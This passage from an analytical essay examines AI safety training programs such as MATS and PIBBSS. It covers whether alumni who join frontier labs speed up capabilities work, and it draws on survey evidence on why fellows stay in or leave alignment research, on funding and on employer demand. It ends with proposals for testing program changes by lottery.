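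Oliver Habryka, who assessed AI Safety Camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought that conclusion was plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts the companies as a harm must count the benefits just as broadly, including a community with a long public record of worrying about AI that can help people decide what to do about it. According to another reply, AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that training programs can hardly speed it up.

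Bergal also thinks the benefits have substantially outweighed the harms, though she leaves most of the opposing arguments aside. She has a stake in the question, since her team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and MATS is among its largest grantees.

Habryka distrusts programs that mostly send people to places where they will have reasons to build more powerful AI. He prefers programs that put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that standard, Kirchner's move to OpenAI looks doubtful even if all his research there was about safety, while a philosopher who writes about AI from a university looks fine. Another participant in the discussion hoped that recent recruitment would produce few new lab employees, and called that "a plus not a minus". AI Safety Camp's organisers take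 a similar view of OpenAI.

The usual reason given for joining a frontier lab is that some safety research needs the best models. Kidd only partly agrees. He thinks interpretability researchers can do excellent work on freely available models, which are now about as capable as the leading models of a year or two ago. Simplex and Timaeus both work outside the labs. But he thinks researchers need newer models to study some problems, including how weaker systems can supervise stronger ones. Kirchner specialises in that problem, so he has a better reason to work at a lab than a neuroscientist who wants to compare artificial neurons with real ones.

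Kidd gave another reason for having safety-minded people at frontier labs. If a company can show that a slightly weaker model is much safer, its competitors lose their excuse for not doing the same, and regulators and insurers can demand it. This depends on customers or governments preferring the safer model, and Kidd admitted that people currently want the best one. He called the race between the labs "very reckless" and thought that governments would have to solve the problem. He and the critics agree about the danger and disagree mainly about whether safety-minded people inside the companies reduce it.

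In a comment on MATS's *Talent needs in technical AI safety* (2024), one reader argued that the fewer safety-minded people want to work at OpenAI, the stronger the case for any one of them to go. That would be true if a lone researcher could still influence the company, but it may take enough colleagues willing to object together. Lab employees can also help the field outside their company. Nina Panickssery joined Anthropic after the summer 2023 MATS program and, according to MATS, has since mentored several cohorts of newcomers at MATS and at another program, SPAR.

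### Scientists who might never have worked on AI

MATS's 2023 defence also relied on its claim that most participants would have gone into AI anyway. The median participant was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. If such a person ends up on a pretraining team, they might have done so without MATS. MATS tried to put off people who mainly wanted a career in AI by requiring prior knowledge of AI safety and paying less than an industry internship. Kidd has defended the low pay as a way to select people who care about the cause.

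This defence is harder to make for a program like PIBBSS. An ecologist who joins a capabilities team after a PIBBSS summer might otherwise have stayed in ecology, so the program may have added someone to capabilities work. But the same reasoning applies to fellows who go into safety. Suppose nine fellows finish a program, and eight go into safety and one into capabilities. If four of the eight would have worked on safety anyway, and the ninth would have done capabilities work anyway, the program has added four people to safety and nobody to capabilities. If none of the nine would otherwise have worked on AI, the program has done some harm by adding one person to capabilities, but it has also added eight to safety, twice as many as in the first case.

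Frontier labs now recruit scientists from other fields directly, which weakens the assumption that an ecologist would otherwise have stayed in ecology. In December 2024, Anthropic began an AI safety fellows program that is open to people from adjacent fields. It pays $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026). MATS offered $15,000 for its 12-week summer 2026 program, or $1,250 a week, plus housing and meals.

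Anthropic also runs a STEM Fellows Program, in which people from all areas of science and engineering spend a few months there to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities in their field". At least the "improve" part is capabilities work. A biologist curious about AI can therefore go straight to a frontier lab and help make its models better at biology without first hearing the case for working on safety. As labs recruit more scientists this way, it becomes more likely that some alignment fellows would otherwise have gone into capabilities work.

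## Why people stay or leave: the reasons programs give, compared

Fellows might leave alignment research for better-paid jobs at frontier labs. The programs have given other reasons, including academic careers, weak machine learning skills and the lack of a next job. They credited their successes to good mentors, shared offices and more experienced fellows.

Hardly any of these explanations come from people who left. Organisers mostly ask fellows for their views as a program ends, when nearly everyone is still there. Much of the evidence is therefore about whether a fellowship went well, which may not determine who is still in the field two years later.

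| Reason | Who cites it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Academic careers limit fellows' time and favour papers | PIBBSS, 2022 | Organisers' impression |
| Too little machine learning | PIBBSS, 2022 to 2024 | Organisers' impression of about five projects, and one affiliate's case |
| Research experience | PIBBSS, 2022 to 2024 | Organisers' impression |
| Working in one place | PIBBSS, 2023 and 2024; MATS | Fellows' comments; a survey |
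| Mentors and peers | MATS | Surveys |
| Support after the program | PIBBSS, 2024; MATS | Feedback without numbers; a survey |
| Money | MATS | Surveys and a count of grants |

### Papers and the pull of the university

After its first summer, PIBBSS concluded that some fellows had conflicting incentives. A doctoral student still has a thesis to finish, so she may spend fewer hours on her alignment project. She also needs publications, so she may choose a question that suits a journal and withhold her results until the paper is ready. The organisers suspected that these incentives were partly why the cohort had produced so little that others could read by the end of the summer. Forum posts would have come out sooner, and other researchers could have criticised the ideas while the fellows were still working on them.

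The organisers did not say how many fellows this affected. For 2023 they planned to push for earlier written results and to be more careful about accepting people with such conflicts. The second change has a drawback, because people with strong ties to a university are also the most likely to connect alignment with other disciplines. Most of the CAIS philosophers could keep working on AI because they had academic posts, and a program that avoided such people would have missed them.

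Papers also help people who want to leave academia for alignment. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked its scholars what stood between them and a successful career in AI safety. The most common answer was their publication record, named by over 60%, compared with 75% in the previous cohort. A fellow who insists on producing a paper may therefore be making a sensible choice for either career. PIBBSS seems to have come to value papers too, since it listed "more publication-ready research outputs" among its improvements in 2024 over 2023.

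### Three remedies for weak machine learning

About five of the 2022 fellows tried to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to current AI models. According to PIBBSS, the projects that made progress were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning. Someone who thinks that training resembles natural selection, for instance, has to work out what in a neural network corresponds to a gene or to fitness, without an established vocabulary. Fellows who studied agency, complex systems or the nature of minds had an easier time, because alignment researchers already use many of their terms. About half of their nine projects went well.

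Five projects are very few to judge by. If two of the five fellows had known machine learning and two of the five projects had succeeded, the successful projects would have belonged to those two fellows by chance one time in ten. The organisers were also judging research progress, and did not report whether fellows who struggled were more likely to leave.

PIBBSS has tried or planned three remedies. For 2023, it intended to teach more machine learning and give more weight to previous experience when choosing people for this kind of project. It later began pairing theorists with experienced engineers, who also show them how to keep their code reusable. The main evidence that pairing works is the improvement PIBBSS reported in Adam Shai's experiments.

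Summer fellows may get less help than Shai, who was an affiliate. In their 2024 feedback, fellows and mentors still asked for more technical support with experiments. This doesn't necessarily mean the support had got worse, because more of that year's projects dealt with current AI systems.

Pairing fellows with engineers helps because people learn technical skills slowly. In the winter 2023–24 MATS program, scholars rated their own technical skills before and after ten weeks of research, and the average rose by about 1.5 points out of 10. But a physicist who has learned to plan experiments but not run them will need another engineer when the program ends. Shai solved this problem by founding an organisation that could hire people, which few fellows will do.

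### Experience, or the choice of experienced people

After its least experienced fellows struggled in 2022, PIBBSS chose more senior people in each of the next two rounds. In its 2024 review, it said that greater seniority had "led to more sophisticated and complete research outputs". This is plausible, since anyone who has finished a doctorate has practised choosing a question that fits the time available.

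Experienced researchers would probably write better papers anywhere, and the mix of people a program admits also affects its retention rate. Suppose that 60% of postdocs and 30% of students stay in alignment whatever the program does for them. Changing a cohort from 5 postdocs and 15 students to 15 postdocs and 5 students would raise retention from 38% to 53% on average, even though the program had become no better at keeping anyone.

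Senior people may not be more likely to stay. Shai was at the end of a postdoc and had to find something new anyway, whereas a tenured professor gives up a great deal by leaving her university and may find it easier to work on AI part-time. PIBBSS could compare its junior and senior fellows using the lists it already has, but its reviews don't include this comparison.

### Prague and London

In 2022, fellows could choose to work from an office in Prague. The next year, they worked remotely for the first half of the program and then spent six weeks there together. Nora and Dusan believed this had contributed significantly to the fellows' research, their understanding of AI risk, and their motivation to work on it. One fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during those weeks. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Prague, because people tend to write up their work in the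 second half of a project wherever they are.

In 2024 the PIBBSS fellows spent all three months at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), where other AI safety researchers also work. One fellow said this was better than working from home or in an office with no alignment researchers. But PIBBSS reported that the cohort needed to be more cohesive, even though its 12 fellows had shared an office for twice as long as the 18 fellows of 2023. They may have spent much of their time with other people at LISA. PIBBSS had also dropped the closing retreat to save money, and later decided that a proper ending mattered more than it had realised. The Cape Town fellowship has a closing retreat again.

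Contact with other people who work in the building may do more for retention than a close-knit cohort, because those people are still there when the fellowship ends and some of them hire. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey became a member of the LISA office after the program, which led to many other connections, including friends in several organisations who passed on information.

MATS comes closest to offering a comparison. In the winter 2023–24 program, the median scholar gained five professional contacts and five potential collaborators, and MATS found that remote scholars gained fewer. But only five of the 63 scholars were remote throughout, and they may have stayed at home because of a job or family, which could also have left them less time to meet people.

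### Mentors and company

Of the 72 alumni in MATS's survey, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Sixty-three percent had met a research collaborator through MATS, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey asked about. Mentors who had little time or experience were generally less useful.

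A mentor can keep a newcomer away from questions that others have already found fruitless. Peers seem to matter because research without an employer can be miserable. One respondent called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and thought they would probably have been less committed to a career in AI safety without the people they had met. Another respondent said MATS had made them feel they had no place in the field and that their interest and involvement had slowed as a result, though they did not blame only MATS.

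These two comments are unusually direct evidence because they connect people's experience of a program with their wish to stay. The percentages are less direct because they measure how much people valued parts of MATS, and most respondents were still doing alignment research. MATS could compare the ratings of the 56 respondents who were doing alignment research with those of the other 16. If both groups valued their peers equally, peers would look less important as a reason for staying.

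PIBBSS has too few mentors to test this easily. It had 11 for its 18 fellows in 2023, and a handful of fellows worked without one. Nora and Dusan thought that arrangement worked well, but they had allowed it only for people who seemed able to work independently. Even those fellows may later wish they had a mentor to vouch for them to an employer.

### When the program ends

Fellows and mentors told PIBBSS in 2024 that the program should offer more structured support after the fellowship, though PIBBSS did not say how many people raised this. A summer is often long enough for a biologist to begin an alignment project but not to finish it. If nobody funds the next six months, she has a good reason to return to biology, even if the project is going well.

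Many alumni still need support months after their program ends. In the MATS survey, which covered alumni who had finished between several months and two years earlier, 46% said they would benefit from more connections to collaborators and 39% from job recommendations.

By the time it wrote its review, MATS had accepted 36 of the 50 scholars from winter 2023–24 who applied for its extension. It considered whether applicants had found their own funding, partly because a grant meant that someone outside MATS had also judged their research. This is reasonable, but people who fail to get a grant may lose their mentor's support and their place in the program at the same time.

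The six-week residency for mathematicians and physicists relied even more on outside money. Its stated goal, in PIBBSS and Iliad's *PIBBSS Research Residency 2026*, was for participants to continue their research by winning philanthropic funding for new research groups or other projects. Six weeks is a short time to produce work a donor would support. Iliad has since replaced this pilot with a month of teaching and a separate three-month fellowship, to give fellows enough time to produce substantial research. The two-year posts that PrincInt advertised with the Fields Institute give mathematicians, at least, longer before they need new funding.

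### Money and the next job

The best data on obstacles come from the same winter program, because MATS asked scholars about them at both the beginning and the end. Most obstacles, including a lack of mentors and collaborators, became less common, but funding became a more common one. By the end, it was second only to publication record.

The scholars had learned how to apply for grants. At the start, 69% felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and at the end 82% felt confident or very confident. Grant writing had become the least common obstacle. MATS gave much of the credit to an assignment it had modelled on the Long-Term Future Fund's application form.

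MATS gave two explanations for the rise in scholars' worries about funding. Fewer mentors had hired their scholars straight after the program than in the previous summer. The scholars had also just received a grant when they answered the first survey, so they were probably not worrying about money then. If the second explanation is right, part of the increase comes from when the questions were asked, and a program that pays a stipend should expect a similar increase with every cohort it surveys this way.

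The fund supported 30 (71%) of the 42 scholars who applied to it for the extension. That is close to the 70% in the earlier example of a researcher living on six-month grants, but these scholars had just spent ten weeks with a mentor and may have found it easier to win a first grant than a fourth. Even people who win every grant may not want to continue, like the respondent who found short grants too stressful.

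Mentors thought that 23 of the 56 scholars they assessed could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year if they wanted one. This estimate doesn't show how many scholars actually received offers.

How much hardship people will accept also depends on why they came. Ryan Kidd of MATS reported that mentors rated the median scholar's commitment to reducing AI risk at 8 out of 10, and gave 85% of scholars a 6 or higher. A 5 meant someone might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. The mentors gave these ratings during a program that provided housing and meals, so the scholars had yet to face the least convenient part of a career in alignment. Nobody has published data on whether scholars with low ratings were more likely to leave.

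Low pay may also keep people from entering. Before the winter program, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it accept about 18 more scholars. Alumni had said that on average they would have come for $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have come without pay. But MATS acknowledged that it could ask only people who had been able to afford to come. A postdoc with children and a salary to replace might have needed much more.

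Programs have often been short of money. Gavin Leech, who had volunteered on the PIBBSS admissions team, commented on its funding appeal that he believed it usually had less than a year's funding, although its strategy needed several years to produce results. A program in that position can't promise anyone two years of support.

At least some organisations have more money now. *Regranting in 2026*, by the grantmaker Manifund, reports that Timaeus has merged with Resolution and won $160 million, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. Someone who struggled to find funding in 2024 might therefore find a job today, but a large grant to one organisation does little for a researcher whose ideas don't fit its plans.

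### What employers wanted in late 2025

At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of whom worked on technical AI safety. Its report summarises their impressions and gives few numbers. The interviewees broadly agreed that the field had plenty of talented beginners but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so an organisation may be unable to hire beginners even when it has the money.

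Employers therefore wanted people who needed little supervision. They trusted their own experience of working with someone, or the word of a researcher they knew, more than degrees, interviews or even publications. This is hard on people from other fields, such as a neuroscientist whose excellent references come from people no alignment employer has heard of. The interviewees also gave ordinary academic references little weight because professors praise all their students. One recommendation from a respected alignment mentor could be the most useful thing the neuroscientist gets from a fellowship.

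Three months is often too short for a fellow to earn a strong reference. Some organisations said they could not tell after a typical fellowship whether a person could work independently or had just worked well under close supervision, so they wanted to watch candidates for longer. Others suggested trials of only four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. Short trials would probably favour candidates who can already run experiments over those still learning the field's vocabulary.

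MATS roughly sorts researchers into Iterators, who quickly run experiments within an existing line of research; Connectors, who create new lines of research; and Amplifiers, who manage projects or help others put research into practice. Employers mostly wanted Iterators. A majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the everyday experimental work. One reader asked whether the predictions in the 2024 version had come true and was told that MATS had not formally checked.

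The interviews were not about particular disciplines, but they have different implications for a philosopher, a biologist and a theoretical physicist.

Philosophers are poorly placed for most of these jobs. PIBBSS found in 2022 that they can start on conceptual alignment questions with little new training, but employers mainly wanted people who could run experiments. Policy is another possibility, since much of the work is explaining technical matters to people outside the field. But policy employers complained that candidates did not know how government works, which they thought people learn mostly by working in it. A philosopher who wants to stay in alignment may do best to keep a university post, as most of the CAIS fellows did.

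A biologist who has run experiments for years already knows how to choose controls and when to give up on an idea. The interviewees called this judgement "research taste" and thought it the hardest skill to teach. The obstacle for a biologist is coding. AI agents can now write much of the code, but the interviewees said that experienced engineers got far more out of them because beginners often accepted badly designed code. Agents have improved a lot in the year since those interviews, so this may matter less now. A biologist still has to know enough to notice when an experiment on a model has measured the wrong thing.

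**A theoretical physicist** is the most likely of the three to be a Connector. Shai and Riechers built a new line of research on a theory that few people in alignment had heard of, and they had to found their own organisation to pursue it. If employers' forecasts for the next two years are right, physicists like Riechers will have more jobs open to them. Until then, a physicist may find it easier to get hired by learning to run experiments on other people's ideas, though that would make poor use of her knowledge.

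None of the three is likely to get a job putting safety methods into a frontier lab's products, because labs mostly fill those posts with their own engineers, who have years of software industry experience.

Many senior academics have supervised doctoral students for years, which is experience the field lacks. It is unclear how well this skill carries over to alignment. A professor of neuroscience can probably tell when a student is stuck, but may not know which alignment questions are worth a year of the student's time. Programs that recruit professors could find out by pairing them with an experienced alignment researcher as a co-supervisor.

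### Why changes between cohorts prove so little

PIBBSS changed its program a good deal from one year to the next, and the results seemed to improve, though the changes may not be the reason.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Research experience | Some had little | About three years more on average | Higher again |
| Place | Optional office in Prague | Six weeks remote, then six in Prague | Three months in London |
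| Retreats | Two | Two | Opening retreat only |
| Reports and symposium | Neither | Three reports and a symposium | Regular reports and a symposium |
| Running the program | Founders and a small team | Two organisers | A newly hired program director |

Nora and Dusan thought that the 2023 fellows stayed surprisingly committed, and that the program had brought more new people into the field than in 2022. By then the fellows were more experienced, worked together in person, wrote reports and presented their research in public. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT between the two summers, so the 2023 applicants may have been more worried about AI before they arrived.

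Suppose that the share of fellows who stay changes by Δ from one cohort to the next, and that the program made four changes with effects b₁ to b₄. Then

Δ = b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + e

where e stands for chance and outside events such as ChatGPT. Organisers can observe only Δ, so they have one equation with five unknowns. Imagine that 8 of 20 fellows stayed in the first cohort and 11 of 18 in the second, a rise of 21 percentage points. The residency could have caused all of it. More experienced fellows could equally have raised the share by 30 points while the extra reports drove some people away. With groups this small, the rise could also be pure chance, as the margin of error is about 31 points.

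The third cohort, in 2024, doesn't help much because PIBBSS changed several things again. It found that the 2024 fellows' research was closer to publication than in 2023, but these fellows were also more senior, had twice as long in a shared office and had a program director to help them.

MATS has the same difficulty. The share of its scholars who named their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the program fell from 75% in summer 2023 to a little over 60% the next winter. MATS thought this was because the winter scholars had focused more on publishable work. But it had also tested some applicants' programming, brought in mostly new mentors, and introduced research managers, who met most scholars every week to discuss their progress. Its explanation for the rise in confidence about grants is more convincing, because the new assignment gave scholars practice in exactly that skill.

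A program could learn much more by varying one thing within a cohort. For example, PIBBSS could choose by lottery which fellows get help from an engineer, then compare the two groups 18 months later. With one cohort of 20, each group would have ten people and the margin of error would be about 44 percentage points, too large to be useful. Four cohorts would reduce it to about 22 points, small enough to detect a large effect.

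PIBBSS could also use the same 80 fellows to test the effect of six months of funding afterwards. A separate lottery could decide who gets the funding, which would create four groups of about 20: engineer and funding, engineer only, funding only, and neither. PIBBSS would judge the engineer's help by comparing the 40 fellows who had it with the 40 who did not. About half of each group would also have funding, so the funding would affect both groups roughly equally. PIBBSS could then compare the fellows who got funding with those who did not. Some fellows would miss out, but PIBBSS has never had enough engineers or money for everyone.
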